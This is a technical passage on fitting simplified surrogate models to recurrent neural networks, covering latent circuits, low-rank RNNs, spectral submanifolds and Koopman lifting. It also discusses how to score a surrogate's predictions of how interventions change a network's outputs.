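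Dabholkar and Barak looked for a way to detect extra states in a fitted model from its predictions alone. They generated data from a model that cycles through four hidden states, then fitted 400 models with between 4 and 15 states, all of which did well at co-smoothing. The true states could be recovered about equally well from all of them, but some fitted models also had extra states that couldn't be predicted from the true ones.

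The few-shot co-smoothing test freezes the fitted model and trains a new readout for a separate group of units, using only $k$ trials. If the model splits one true state into two, the readout has to learn the same output twice, with less data for each copy. In a simple case with two time steps, the expected loss is about $1/k$ with the split and $1/(2k)$ without it. This difference shrinks as $k$ grows, so the test needs a small $k$.

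With $k = 6$, the few-shot test identified the models with fewer extra states among those with nearly identical co-smoothing scores. Giving the models fewer units to predict from made co-smoothing harder but did not separate them. On monkey recordings, where the ground truth was unknown, Dabholkar and Barak checked how well each model's latent variables could be predicted from those of other models. The few-shot scores agreed with this check, unlike the ordinary co-smoothing scores. But they used one dataset and chose $k = 128$ partly because it separated the models, so this evidence is weaker than that from the simulations.

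Versteeg, McCart and colleagues combine several scores in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026), which began in 2025 as the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*. They train recurrent networks on tasks, simulate neural recordings from the networks' units, fit surrogates to the recordings and compare the surrogates with the original networks. On a three-bit memory task like Sussillo and Barak's, they fitted 35 surrogates with 2 to 64 latent variables. The smallest surrogates reconstructed the activity poorly. Larger ones reconstructed it well, but State $R^2$ fell as the number of latent variables increased. Surrogates with 8 to 16 latent variables best matched how quickly nearby states in the network converge or separate.

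Another network stored a stimulus in the timing of an oscillation. With larger surrogates of this network, the $R^2$ for reconstructed firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while State $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Choosing surrogates by reconstruction would therefore favour those with less accurate latent variables. Those latent variables also suggested the wrong mechanism, in which the network stores the memory in its average level of activity, even though a State $R^2$ of 0.92 would look excellent on its own.

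Inputs can also make a surrogate look more accurate than it is. On a task of moving a simulated arm, even a linear surrogate seemed to capture the network's activity. Versteeg and colleagues warn that much of the structure in the surrogate's activity could have come from the detailed sensory inputs they gave it. When surrogates had to infer the inputs on the three-bit task, some used the inferred inputs to carry the memory. Their activity was almost identical to the network's, but they had none of its important fixed points.

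None of these comparisons measures how a network responds to an intervention on its activity, and two networks with the same activity can respond differently to the same intervention.

### When correlation is enough

Correlation doesn't change when every prediction is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same constant. Suppose the true gains at three layers are 1, 2 and 3, and a surrogate predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is 1, even though every prediction is twice the true value. The squared errors add up to $1 + 4 + 9 = 14$. Predicting the average gain of 2 at every layer would give a total of 2, so $R^2$ is $1 - 14/2 = -6$.

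These predictions are accurate enough for choosing a layer, because they correctly identify the third as having the largest gain, but not for choosing a dose. The surrogate predicts that a strength of 1 at the third layer will raise the output by 6, but the actual increase is only 3. If the intervention is spread over all three layers, each contributes its intended share of the effect, but the total is again half of what was intended.

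If the predictions are off by a constant factor, one test run on the network is enough to correct them. A constant offset can be more serious. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 also correlate perfectly with true gains of −1, 0 and 1, but at the first layer the intervention would push the output in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

A surrogate's predicted gains can correlate highly with the true gains across all layers without identifying the best layer. When the surrogate is used to choose a layer, comparing the true gain at that layer with the largest true gain at any layer is more informative. This matters for Nettasinghe and Joseph's linear model of the layers because they report its accuracy as correlations.

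### Baselines

A score means little without a simple alternative to compare it with. The simplest is "no effect", which predicts an unchanged output. For true gains of 1, 2 and 3, its squared errors also add up to 14, so the surrogate with the perfect correlation does no better. Scores should be based on the change in the output rather than the output itself. If an intervention moves the output from 100 to 102, a prediction of no change is within 2% of the final value but misses the entire effect.

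Another baseline predicts the average effect of past interventions, perhaps separately for each layer and strength. If adding almost any vector at an early layer lowers the output by a similar amount, this average will predict well without any model of the dynamics. A surrogate has to predict more accurately than this average to show that it captures differences between interventions or prompts.

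Comparing the surrogate with a random subspace of the same dimension tests whether its particular latent variables matter. The fitting procedure stays the same, but the columns of $Q$ are chosen at random. On average, a random $k$-dimensional subspace of an $n$-dimensional state space captures a fraction $k/n$ of any given vector's squared length, which is 16% for 8 dimensions out of 50 but only 0.8% for 32 out of 4,096. In a large model, a random subspace will therefore miss most of the intervention and predict almost no effect, which makes it easy to beat. A fairer baseline includes the direction of the intervention and chooses only the remaining directions at random.

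### Three kinds of output

For language models, papers use the word "output" for three different targets, and success on one doesn't guarantee success on another.

The easiest quantity to predict is a projection of the last hidden state, $z = w \cdot y$, where $w$ is a fixed direction such as one associated with positive sentiment. It involves no sampling and is linear in the state, which suits a linear surrogate. But the projection can increase without the text becoming more positive.

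The probabilities of the next token are closer to what the model does. The model gives each token a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The same change in a token's score can therefore change its probability by very different amounts. If an intervention adds 2 to one token's score and leaves the others alone, a probability of 50% becomes 88%, but 1% becomes only 7%, and 99% becomes 99.9%. To predict the change in probability, a surrogate needs the starting probabilities as well as the changes in the scores.

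Most people who steer a model care about its behaviour over a whole response, such as whether it refuses a request or stays polite, and small effects on each token can accumulate over that length. Suppose an intervention raises the chance that the model brings up a certain topic from 0.1% to 1% at each token. If tokens were independent, the chance of the topic appearing somewhere in a 200-token response would rise from 18% to 87%. In practice, each token depends on the ones before it, so an early change can alter everything that follows.

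Behaviour is also harder to measure. Someone has to judge each response, and the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs. If a behaviour occurs half the time and a researcher samples 20 responses, the measured rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even a perfect surrogate would often seem wrong by that much.

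## Small recurrent circuits fitted to recurrent networks

Recurrent networks trained on simple decision tasks avoid most of these measurement problems because each trial produces a single choice, and a researcher can alter any weight or activation, run thousands of trials and count how the choices change. Langdon and Engel used such a network to test their latent circuit, a surrogate whose eight latent variables form a small recurrent network.

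### Fitting the latent circuit

In the colour and motion task, the cue appears briefly and the stimulus follows after a short delay. Red and rightward motion both call for the choice "right", while green and leftward motion call for "left". The strength of each feature varies from trial to trial, and the two often point to opposite choices, so the network has to remember which feature was cued and ignore the other. It has six inputs: one for each cue, and one each for red, green, leftward motion and rightward motion. It has two outputs, one for each choice. Of its 50 units, 40 can only excite other units and 10 can only inhibit them.

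The circuit has one node for each input and output, eight in all. During the fit, each input feeds only its own node and each output reads only from its own choice node, so every node has a known meaning. The network also uses roughly eight dimensions, since the eight directions in which its activity varies most account for 97.9% of the variance.

At each step of the fit, the circuit runs a batch of trials, given only the task inputs and some random noise. The optimiser then adjusts $Q$ and the circuit's connections to reduce the errors in activity and output, without using the network's weights.

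The columns of $Q$ have to stay perpendicular, with length one, while all this happens. Langdon and Engel ensure this by building $Q$ from an unrestricted 50-by-50 matrix $B$:

$$A = B - B^T, \qquad Q = \text{the first eight columns of } (I + A)(I - A)^{-1}$$

Every $B$ gives a valid $Q$, so the optimiser can change $B$ freely. Fixing the length of each column of $Q$ matters because otherwise one could double a node's activity and halve its column without changing the predicted activity. The fit would then not determine the strength of the connections to and from that node.

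The fitted circuit reached an $r^2$ of 0.96 on test trials. This measures the accuracy of a rollout, since the network's activity doesn't correct the circuit while it runs. However, the test trials didn't include any interventions.

Because the optimiser sometimes gets stuck on a poor solution, Langdon and Engel fit 100 circuits to each network from different random starts and keep the ten that best match the test trials. Across 200 networks, the connections of the best circuit had an average correlation of 0.98 with those of the other nine.

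Langdon and Engel tested whether such agreement could arise merely because few circuits can do the task. They shuffled the network's activity between types of trial, kept the inputs and correct outputs the same, and fitted new circuits to the shuffled activity. These circuits did the task almost as well as the originals (scoring 0.88 against 0.91), but their connections varied much more. In one example, the correlation with the best original circuit was only 0.45. The network's activity therefore constrains the circuit beyond what the task requires.

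In the fitted circuit, the red and right-motion nodes excite the "right" choice node, and the green and left-motion nodes excite the "left" one. The colour-cue node inhibits both motion nodes, and the motion-cue node inhibits both colour nodes. The cue therefore suppresses the irrelevant feature before it reaches the choice nodes, leaving it too weak to affect the choice.

### From the circuit's connections to the network's weights

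If the circuit describes the network correctly, its connections should be visible in the network's weights. Write $W$ for the network's recurrent weights and $w$ for the circuit's. If $y = Qx$ at every moment, then $\dot{y} = Q\dot{x}$. Multiplying by $Q^T$ gives $Q^T\dot{y} = \dot{x}$, because $Q^TQ$ is the identity matrix. Substituting the two update rules and cancelling the decay terms leaves

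$$Q^T f(WQx + W_{in}\,s) = f(wx + w_{in}\,s).$$

Because $f$ changes only negative numbers, it has no effect when everything inside the brackets is positive:

$$Q^T W Q\,x + Q^T W_{in}\,s = wx + w_{in}\,s$$

If this holds for a wide enough range of $x$ and $s$, the matrices on the two sides must be equal, so $Q^T W Q = w$ and $Q^T W_{in} = w_{in}$.

Langdon and Engel acknowledge that the range is probably not wide enough, because the inputs and latent variables of a simple task vary in only a few directions. The equations may therefore hold only approximately. They calculated $Q^TWQ$ from the trained network's weights and found a correlation of 0.89 with the circuit's connections. The fit had used only activity and outputs, so this is good evidence for the circuit.

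One entry of the equation shows how to translate an intervention. The connection from node $j$ to node $i$ is $w_{ij} = q_i^T W q_j$, a weighted sum of all the network's weights. Adding $\delta\,q_i q_j^T$ to $W$ changes it by

$$q_i^T(\delta\,q_i q_j^T)q_j = \delta\,(q_i^Tq_i)(q_j^Tq_j) = \delta.$$

For any other connection, at least one of the two products in brackets involves two different columns of $Q$. These columns are perpendicular, so that product is zero and the connection stays the same. The matrix $q_i q_j^T$ has rank one, meaning every row is a multiple of the same row.

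In a network of four units, for example, node 1 might be spread equally over units 1 and 2, and node 2 over units 3 and 4. Then $q_1 = (1,1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q_2 = (0,0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. To reduce the connection from node 2 to node 1 by 0.2, we reduce each of the four weights from units 3 and 4 to units 1 and 2 by 0.1.

If a linear network's subspace is exactly invariant, this kind of change keeps it invariant. If $WQ = Qw$, then $(W + \delta\,q_iq_j^T)Q = Q(w + \delta\,e_ie_j^T)$, where $e_ie_j^T$ has a one in row $i$, column $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The altered circuit then describes the altered network exactly. Most other weight changes break this invariance. In the four-unit example, suppose we raise the weight from unit 3 to unit 1 by 0.1 and lower the weight from unit 3 to unit 2 by the same amount. The circuit's connections don't change, so it predicts no effect. But units 1 and 2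 now receive different inputs, and the activity leaves the subspace.

### What happened when the weights changed

Langdon and Engel first weakened the circuit's inhibition from the motion cue's node to the colour nodes, and colour began to influence the circuit's choices on trials where only motion should have mattered. They then made the corresponding rank-one change to the network's weights, and colour influenced the network's choices in a similar way.

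The second intervention weakened the excitatory connection from the red node to the "right" choice node. The circuit chose "right" less often on colour trials, and so did the network after the corresponding change.

Both predictions were correct about the direction of the effect and the type of trial affected. Langdon and Engel compare plots of how often the circuit and the network chose "right" at each strength of colour and motion, and describe the effects as similar. This is weaker evidence than an $R^2$ for the change in choices, which would show whether the circuit also predicts how large an effect a given weight change has. A comparison with random rank-one changes of the same size would show how much the effect depends on choosing these particular weights.

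The circuit also fits with an older explanation of how such networks select the relevant feature. In 2013, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues linearised a recurrent network's dynamics and found that each context has its own "selection vector". Inputs along this vector push the network towards a choice, and inputs perpendicular to it have no lasting effect. Langdon and Engel found selection vectors in their own 200 networks and in the circuits fitted to them. They conclude that the selection vector is a local linear description of the suppression in the circuit. A linear description can predict the effect of a small push to the activity but, unlike the circuit, it doesn't specify how the dynamics would change if a connection became weaker.

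### Directions that carry information but don't drive choices

To see why earlier correlation-based methods had found little suppression of the irrelevant feature, Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to predict the strength and direction of the motion from their network's activity. The decoder explained 53% of the variance on test data. The network represented motion along the decoder's direction as strongly on colour trials, where motion was irrelevant, as on motion trials. But the same activity showed clear suppression of motion on colour trials when measured along the direction given by the circuit's motion nodes.

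They then pushed the network's activity along each direction with the same strength. Pushing along the circuit's direction made the network choose as if there were more rightward motion, while pushing along the decoder's direction had little effect.

Like any probe, a decoder can read activity that has no influence on the output. For example, a decoder could read motion from a unit that copied the motion input and sent nothing to the rest of the network, but changing that unit's activity would not affect the output. A decoder's weights also cancel unrelated activity, so they can differ from the pattern of activity that motion produces. The experiment therefore shows that this decoder was a poor guide to where to intervene, but other correlation-based methods might do better.

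Langdon and Engel tested the role of interactions more directly on the recordings that had started the disagreement, from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing a similar task. A latent circuit fitted to these recordings showed suppression. When they set all the connections between its nodes to zero and fitted it again, the suppression was weaker, as in the earlier analyses. The circuit's $r^2$ values of 0.88 and 0.76 describe only activity inside the fitted subspace, which held 11% of the total variance in one monkey and 7% in the other. Nobody intervened on the monkeys' activity to check which description was right.

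### Low-rank networks

Another way to obtain a surrogate is to keep every unit and simplify the weights. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic, in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* (2022), introduced a method of this kind called LINT, short for Low-rank Inference from Neural Trajectories. Their networks apply the activation function before the weights:

$$\dot{y} = -y + W f(y) + W_{in}\,s$$

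Here $f$ is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. LINT requires the weight matrix to have a low rank $R$. In the simplest case, $R = 1$, the matrix is $W = \frac{1}{N} m n^T$, where $N$ is the number of units and $m$ and $n$ are lists of $N$ numbers. The recurrent input to the units is then

$$W f(y) = m \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j f(y_j).$$

The sum is a single number, so the recurrent weights can only push the activity along $m$, however the units behave. A task input with weights $I$ can only push it along $I$. Any activity in other directions decays. With one input, the state therefore settles into the form $y = xm + vI$, where $v$ is a smoothed copy of the input, and the latent variable $x$ follows

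$$\dot{x} = -x + \frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j f(x m_j + v I_j).$$

A network of any size with rank-one weights thus has one latent variable, plus one smoothed variable per input. A rank-$R$ network has $R$ vectors like $m$ and $R$ latent variables. The subspace is invariant by construction. Additive interventions are also easy to include, because adding activity along a fixed direction $d$ is equivalent to adding an input with weights $d$.

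Even a one-variable low-rank surrogate can have a complicated update rule, because the rule still sums over all the units. Low-rank networks with enough units can approximate any dynamical system with $R$ variables. For 512 units, $m$ and $n$ contain 1,024 numbers, far fewer than the 262,144 in a full weight matrix but far more than the 64 connections between the eight nodes of the latent circuit.

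LINT fits the surrogate by giving it the same inputs as the original network and adjusting $m$, $n$ and the input weights to minimise the squared difference in $f(y)$ between the two networks, summed over units, time steps and trial types. The loss doesn't include the task output. The user increases the surrogate's rank until the fit stops improving.

Valente and colleagues first tried to recover networks whose weights really were low-rank:

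| Task | Rank | Correlation of effective weights | Correlation of all weights | $R^2$ of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision between two options | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Holding a stimulus in memory | 2 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Decision that depends on context | 1 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Comparing a stimulus with an earlier one | 2 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

The effective weights keep only the part of $n$ that lies along $m$ and the input weights. In a linear network, the rest of $n$ has no effect on the latent variable, so it can't be inferred from the activity. This explains why the fit recovers the full weights poorly but usually recovers the effective weights well. The last task is an exception, with the highest $R^2$ for activity but the worst recovery of the effective weights. A close fit to activity therefore did not guarantee the right connections, even when the surrogate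 had the correct form and rank.

They then applied LINT to ordinary trained networks with no limit on rank. For the context task, a rank-one surrogate reproduced the activity well and performed the task correctly when connected to the original network's readout. The comparison task needed rank two. Keeping only the largest components of the trained weight matrix required a rank of four or five for similar accuracy on the context task. The trained matrix therefore contains much structure that matters little for activity during the task.

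Harder tasks need more latent variables. When a network had to repeat the $K$-th most recent input, the required rank grew in proportion to $K$. This growth is encouragingly slow, since the number of possible memories doubles with each additional input.

### Predicting what happens when units go silent

LINT's surrogate has one unit for every unit of the original network, so it can easily represent the silencing of a unit by removing that unit's term from the sum in the update rule. Silencing is harder to represent in the latent circuit, because each unit of the original network contributes to several nodes.

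For the context task, Valente and colleagues sorted the surrogate's units by their fitted weights and found two groups with strong inputs from the context cues. These tanh units respond strongly to small changes in their input when the input is near zero, and hardly at all when it is large. Each cue moves one group's input towards zero and the other's away from it, which determines which signal can influence the choice.

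Silencing either group in the surrogate reduced performance in one context but not the other. Silencing the same units in the original network had the same effect. The groups would have been hard to find without the surrogate because they weren't visible in the original network's weights.

This intervention is a demanding test because it removes whole groups of units instead of changing the activity slightly, and the surrogate was fitted without it. Removing the groups could have made the network's other weights, which the rank-one surrogate omits, more important. The comparison covered accuracy in each context and the pattern of errors, but a surrogate could match both without predicting how activity changes during a trial.

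Valente and colleagues also found that LINT's directions were close to those from a standard correlation-based method, which seems to conflict with Langdon and Engel's results. The two groups used different activation functions, which may explain part of the difference.

### Adding noise

LINT and similar methods assume that the same starting state and inputs always lead to the same activity. If a system is noisy, such a surrogate has to explain the variation in another way, for instance with extra latent variables whose chaotic behaviour looks random. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, add noise to the latent variables themselves:

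$$\dot{x} = -x + N^T f(Mx) + \Gamma\,\xi$$

The columns of the matrices $M$ and $N$ play the roles of $m$ and $n$, $\xi$ is random noise, and $\Gamma$ sets its size. Because of the noise, the surrogate predicts a distribution of paths, so a fair test compares distributions rather than single runs.

Fitting it is harder because many noisy paths could have produced the same data. Pals and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which follows many simulated copies of the latent variables. At each time step, the method proposes a next state for every copy by combining the surrogate's prediction with the data. It then weights each copy by how well that copy explains the data and resamples, duplicating likely copies and dropping unlikely ones. The weights also give an estimate of how probable the data are under the surrogate, and the fit adjusts the parameters to increase this estimate.

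A model with three latent variables and noise, fitted to one minute of brain recordings from 64 scalp electrodes, produced samples about as realistic as those from an earlier method that used no noise and needed 16 latent variables. The model had 3,920 trainable parameters, compared with 17,952 for the earlier method.

The reduction to a few variables requires the noise to push the activity only along the columns of $M$. If every unit had its own independent noise, the activity would keep leaving the subspace. Linear low-rank networks can handle such noise by doubling the number of latent variables, but Pals and colleagues note that this doesn't work for nonlinear ones.

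Pals and colleagues also made it much easier to find a surrogate's fixed points. If each unit's activation function consists of two straight pieces, $N$ units divide the state space into $2^N$ regions, and the dynamics are linear within each. An exhaustive search would solve for a fixed point in every region. A low-rank network can reach only the regions that its subspace crosses, and for rank two there are at most $1 + N + N(N-1)/2$ of these. With 50 units, that is at most 1,276 regions instead of about $10^{15}$. They used this to find all 17 fixed points of one rank-two network.

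Their tests included new inputs, such as reach directions missing from recordings of a monkey's movements, but not interventions on the activity. The stochastic version is less useful for an artificial network that runs without noise, because the same starting state and inputs always produce the same result. It may still help if a few latent variables capture most of the dynamics and noise can represent the rest. But an intervention could change this omitted activity, and the fitted noise would then be wrong.

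### Different networks, different circuits

Fitting a surrogate takes work, so it would be useful to fit it to one network and apply it to others trained on the same task. Each new network would need at least its own embedding, because unit 7 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 7 in another. Whether the same circuit can be reused is a harder question.

Langdon and Engel fitted circuits to 200 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The circuits formed three clusters. In the largest, the circuits treated left and right symmetrically. In the other two, the cues inhibited the nodes for one side more strongly, and stronger self-excitation of those nodes compensated. The circuits in all three clusters used suppression, and the networks performed the task about equally well.

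They then applied circuits fitted to some networks to others, keeping each circuit's connections fixed and fitting only a new $Q$. The fits were significantly worse when the two networks came from different clusters. Two networks can therefore behave the same on the task and share a general mechanism but still need different surrogates.

The differences are larger between networks with different activation functions. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained 100-unit networks, each with one of three common functions: ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), the sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) and tanh. For each function, they trained 100 networks in which every unit either excites or inhibits all its targets, and 100 without this restriction.

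Eight-node latent circuits with matching activation functions were fitted to the ten best networks of each type. The circuits explained 71% to 81% of the variance in activity for ReLU and sigmoid networks, and 89% to 92% for tanh networks. All of them reproduced the task output with an $R^2$ of at least 95%.

The ReLU and sigmoid circuits used suppression, as in Langdon and Engel's network. In the tanh circuits, the cue instead pushes the nodes for the irrelevant feature to the top of the tanh curve and the nodes for the relevant feature to the bottom, so that their effects on the output cancel. The stimulus then moves the relevant nodes up onto the steep part of the curve, which changes the output. The irrelevant nodes are already near their maximum, so additional input hardly affects them. Valente and colleagues found a similar mechanism in their own tanh networks, where the cues also move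 units between the steep and flat parts of the curve.

Both mechanisms ignore the irrelevant feature at ordinary strengths, but they behave differently when it is very strong. For example, suppose the cue shifts the input of the irrelevant node by −2 in a ReLU circuit and by +2 in a tanh circuit. The table gives the change in the node's activation:

| Strength of the irrelevant input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
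|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU node, suppressed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Tanh node, saturated | 0 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

A strong enough input overcomes the suppression, but no input can push the tanh node above 1. The circuits therefore predict that very strong irrelevant stimuli will influence ReLU and sigmoid networks but not tanh networks. Tolmachev and Engel confirmed this by giving the networks stimuli stronger than any in training. The test changed the task inputs and not the activity, but it took the networks outside the range used to fit the circuits. A ReLU circuit would have wrongly predicted the tanh network's response, even though both networks do the original task correctly.

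A small mismatch in activation functions does less harm. Langdon and Engel fitted ReLU circuits to networks that used softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU. The circuit again showed suppression, and in an example network its connections had a correlation of 0.88 with $Q^TWQ$, almost the same as for a ReLU network. The match was strong in all the softplus networks that learned the task. It also stayed strong when each unit's response was multiplied by a different factor between 0.5 and 1.5.

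There is no general rule for which activation functions lead to similar circuits. Tolmachev and Engel compared networks' activity and fixed points on two other tasks, deciding whether an input exceeds a threshold and remembering a number. Sigmoid networks often differed as much from ReLU networks as from tanh networks on these tasks. The surrogate's activation function also affects how many latent variables it needs. Three tanh units are enough for the three-bit memory task that Sussillo and Barak studied, because each can store one bit by exciting itself. A ReLU surrogate needs more variables for the same task because a single ReLU unit can't hold two stable values.

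Before using a surrogate on a new network, one can repeat Langdon and Engel's transfer test by keeping the circuit fixed, fitting a new $Q$ and checking whether the fit gets worse. If it does, the circuit needs refitting. A good fit is less conclusive because it shows only that the circuit matches activity during the task, so the safest next step is to repeat at least one of the original interventions on the new network.

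## Nonlinear manifolds and lifted linear models

Latent circuits assume that a network's activity stays close to a flat subspace, $y = Qx$. If the activity follows a curved path instead, a flat surrogate needs extra variables just to contain the curve. ReLU circuits have a piecewise-linear update rule, but their embedding is still flat. One remedy is to bend the embedding. Another is to add variables until the update rule becomes linear. A network of two units illustrates both:

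$$y_1' = a\,y_1, \qquad y_2' = b\,y_2 + c\,y_1^2$$

Let $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.51$. Unit 1 loses 10% of its activation at each step, while unit 2 keeps 30% and receives 0.51 times the square of unit 1. The only straight line that the network stays on once it starts there is $y_1 = 0$, which is useless for describing unit 1 because unit 1 is always zero there. The curve $y_2 = y_1^2$ is also invariant. The network moves from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.9, 0.81)$ and then to $(0.81, 0.656)$, and all three states are on the curve.

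### Extending a fixed point's slow directions

Marraffa and colleagues look for curves and surfaces of this kind in trained recurrent networks. They start from a fixed point and calculate the eigenvectors of the Jacobian, the directions it only stretches or shrinks. In the example, the fixed point is $(0, 0)$, and a small disturbance shrinks by a factor of 0.9 along unit 1 and 0.3 along unit 2, so unit 1 is the slow direction. A spectral submanifold is the smoothest invariant surface tangent to the chosen slow directions at the fixed point.

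To find it here, try $y_2 = h\,y_1^2$. The next state is on the same curve if $h\,a^2 y_1^2 = b\,h\,y_1^2 + c\,y_1^2$, so

$$h = \frac{c}{a^2 - b} = \frac{0.51}{0.81 - 0.3} = 1.$$

If $b$ equaled $a^2$, no value of $h$ would work. This is a resonance, and the theory guarantees a spectral submanifold only when there are no resonances.

For a trained network, Marraffa and colleagues hold the task inputs constant, find a fixed point and put its slowest directions in the columns of a matrix $V$. They choose how many to include by looking for a large gap between the slow and fast rates. At an unstable fixed point, they use the directions that grow. They then simulate the network and fit

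$$y = Vx + H\,\phi(x), \qquad x = V^T y,$$

where $y$ is measured from the fixed point and $\phi(x)$ lists products of the latent variables, such as $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$, up to a chosen degree. The matrix $H$ bends the flat subspace to bring it as close as possible to the simulated activity. Fitting a second polynomial to the rate of change of $x$ gives the update rule.

### What happens to a push off the surface

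Nearby states move toward the surface because the directions left out of it decay faster than the directions it includes. In the example, the distance from the curve is $d = y_2 - y_1^2$, and substituting the update rule gives $d' = 0.3\,d$. The distance shrinks by 70% at each step, while the value of unit 1 shrinks by only 10%.

Suppose someone adds 1 to unit 2 when the network is at $(1, 1)$. A surrogate with the single variable $x = y_1$ doesn't register the push:

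| Steps after the intervention | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 2 in the network | 2 | 1.11 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Unit 2 according to the surrogate | 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The surrogate is wrong at first, but soon becomes accurate. If the output depends on unit 2 immediately after the push, this delay matters.

A push off the surface can also have a lasting effect. In the earlier linear network, where unit 2 fed into unit 1, adding 1 to unit 2 eventually had the same effect as adding 3.33 to unit 1. States that eventually follow the same path along the surface form a fibre, which crosses the surface at one point. The encoder should therefore send a pushed state to that point, which may not be the nearest one on the surface. This is the closure condition in geometric form. *Invariant spectral foliations with applications to model order reduction and synthesis* (Szalai, 2019)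 defines a family of such sets as invariant when a smaller map can predict, from the set a state is in, which set the full dynamics will move it to next.

Haller and Kaszás (2024), in *Data-Driven Linearization of Dynamical Systems*, note that one or two recorded trajectories are generally enough to fit dynamics on the surface, but constructing the fibres of a nonlinear system from data is challenging. Marraffa and colleagues' encoder, $V^T y$, projects the state perpendicularly onto the slow directions. According to *Data-Driven Nonlinear Model Reduction to Spectral Submanifolds via Oblique Projection* (2025), which fits a slanted projection for a vibrating beam, strongly non-normal systems need that kind of projection instead. A system is non-normal when its eigenvectors aren't perpendicular, and the one-way connections common in trained networks can cause this. The perpendicular encoder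 may therefore misjudge the lasting effect of an intervention even when the surface is accurate.

### Three recurrent networks

Marraffa and colleagues reduced three networks to one or two variables:

| Task | Units | Latent variables | Distance from surface | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing according to context | 100 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.03 |
| Producing a sine wave | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
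| Remembering an angle | 256 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

All the errors are approximate. The rollout error is a normalised average distance between the network's path and the surrogate's. For the decision network, the errors are measured with the stimulus on. The plotted comparison begins only after the fast activity has decayed, so it omits the period when a push off the surface would make the predictions least accurate.

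The sine-wave network has the largest error, but its surrogate oscillates at almost the right frequency, 1.92 Hz compared with 1.91 Hz in the network. A timing error could explain the large error, because on a circular path a prediction that lags by 8% of a cycle is half a radius from the true position. Such a surrogate would be good enough to predict how an input changes the frequency, but not to predict the output at a particular moment.

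In the decision network, the curve contains an unstable fixed point between two stable ones, one for each choice. The network's choice depends on which side of the unstable point its activity starts, and the task inputs move that point. At one input strength, the input pushes activity along the curve towards the wrong choice, but the starting state is still on the correct side of the unstable point, so the network chooses correctly. Predicting the choice from the input's direction alone would give the wrong answer in this case.

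One polynomial couldn't cover the whole range of inputs, so Marraffa and colleagues fitted the dynamics on the attracting curve separately at different input strengths. As the relevant sensory input goes from −0.015 to 0.020, pairs of fixed points appear or vanish four times. These points include the unstable one from which they had constructed the curve, but they proved that an attracting curve persists throughout the range.

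They tested the surrogates on new trajectories, varied the task inputs, and extended the analysis of the decision network to small, bounded noise. They did not test any intervention on the networks' activity or weights. The decision surrogate predicts that pushing activity along the curve should reverse the choice only if the push carries the activity past the unstable point. A few runs of the network with pushes of different sizes would test this.

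### Line and ring attractors

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues described activity in the decision task as following a line attractor, a row of slow points that draws in nearby activity. Marraffa and colleagues define this line more precisely. Before the stimulus appears, the line is the spectral submanifold of a stable fixed point, and activity on it slowly approaches that point. During the stimulus, the line is the curve leading from an unstable fixed point to the two stable ones.

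The memory network seemed to have a ring attractor, a circle of slow points whose positions represent different angles. Marraffa and colleagues found only two fixed points on the circle, one stable and one unstable. The ring consists of two paths from the unstable point to the stable one, one around each side. Near the stable point, activity moves toward the ring about 100 times as fast as along it, so the network can hold an angle long enough to answer. Given enough time, almost every remembered angle would drift to the same value.

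These definitions lead to different predictions about interventions. If a line or ring consisted entirely of fixed points, a push along it would have a permanent effect. In Marraffa and colleagues' account, activity instead drifts slowly towards a stable point after the push. They argue that a continuous set of fixed points is unlikely in a trained network because a small change to the weights can destroy it, whereas the structures they describe survive such changes. They also suggest that the same kind of ring occurs in all networks trained on short-term memory, but their evidence comes from a single network.

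### Adding variables until the update is linear

In the 1930s, the mathematician Bernard Koopman proposed describing a system through measurements of its state. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, define the Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ by

$$(\mathcal{K}g)(y) = g(F(y)),$$

where $g$ is any measurement, such as the activation of one unit or its square. The operator gives the value that the measurement will have one step later. It is linear even when $F$ is not, because the next value of a weighted sum of measurements is the weighted sum of their next values.

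There are infinitely many possible measurements, however. An exact surrogate needs a finite list in which the next value of each measurement is a weighted sum of the current ones. For the two-unit network, it is enough to add the square of unit 1 as a third variable. Since $y_1' = a\,y_1$, its square follows $(y_1^2)' = a^2 y_1^2$. With $x = (y_1,\, y_2,\, y_1^2)$, the update is

$$x' = \begin{pmatrix} a & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & b & c \\ 0 & 0 & a^2 \end{pmatrix} x.$$

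Adding the extra variable is called lifting. The lifted model satisfies closure exactly and includes both original units, so it can predict the effect of any change to their activity. It also contains the curve from the other method, because $x_2 - x_3$ is the distance from that curve and shrinks to 30% of its previous value at each step.

Interventions can still be nonlinear in the lifted state when the update is linear. Adding 1 to unit 1 raises its square by 3 if the unit was at 1, but by 5 if it was at 2, so the changed state has to go through the encoder again. Adding 1 only to $x_1$ in $x = (1, 1, 1)$ gives $(2, 1, 1)$, which doesn't correspond to any state of the network. The surrogate then predicts 0.81 for unit 2 at the next step instead of the correct 2.34. Mezić and colleagues also point out limitations of exact linear models for systems with inputs.

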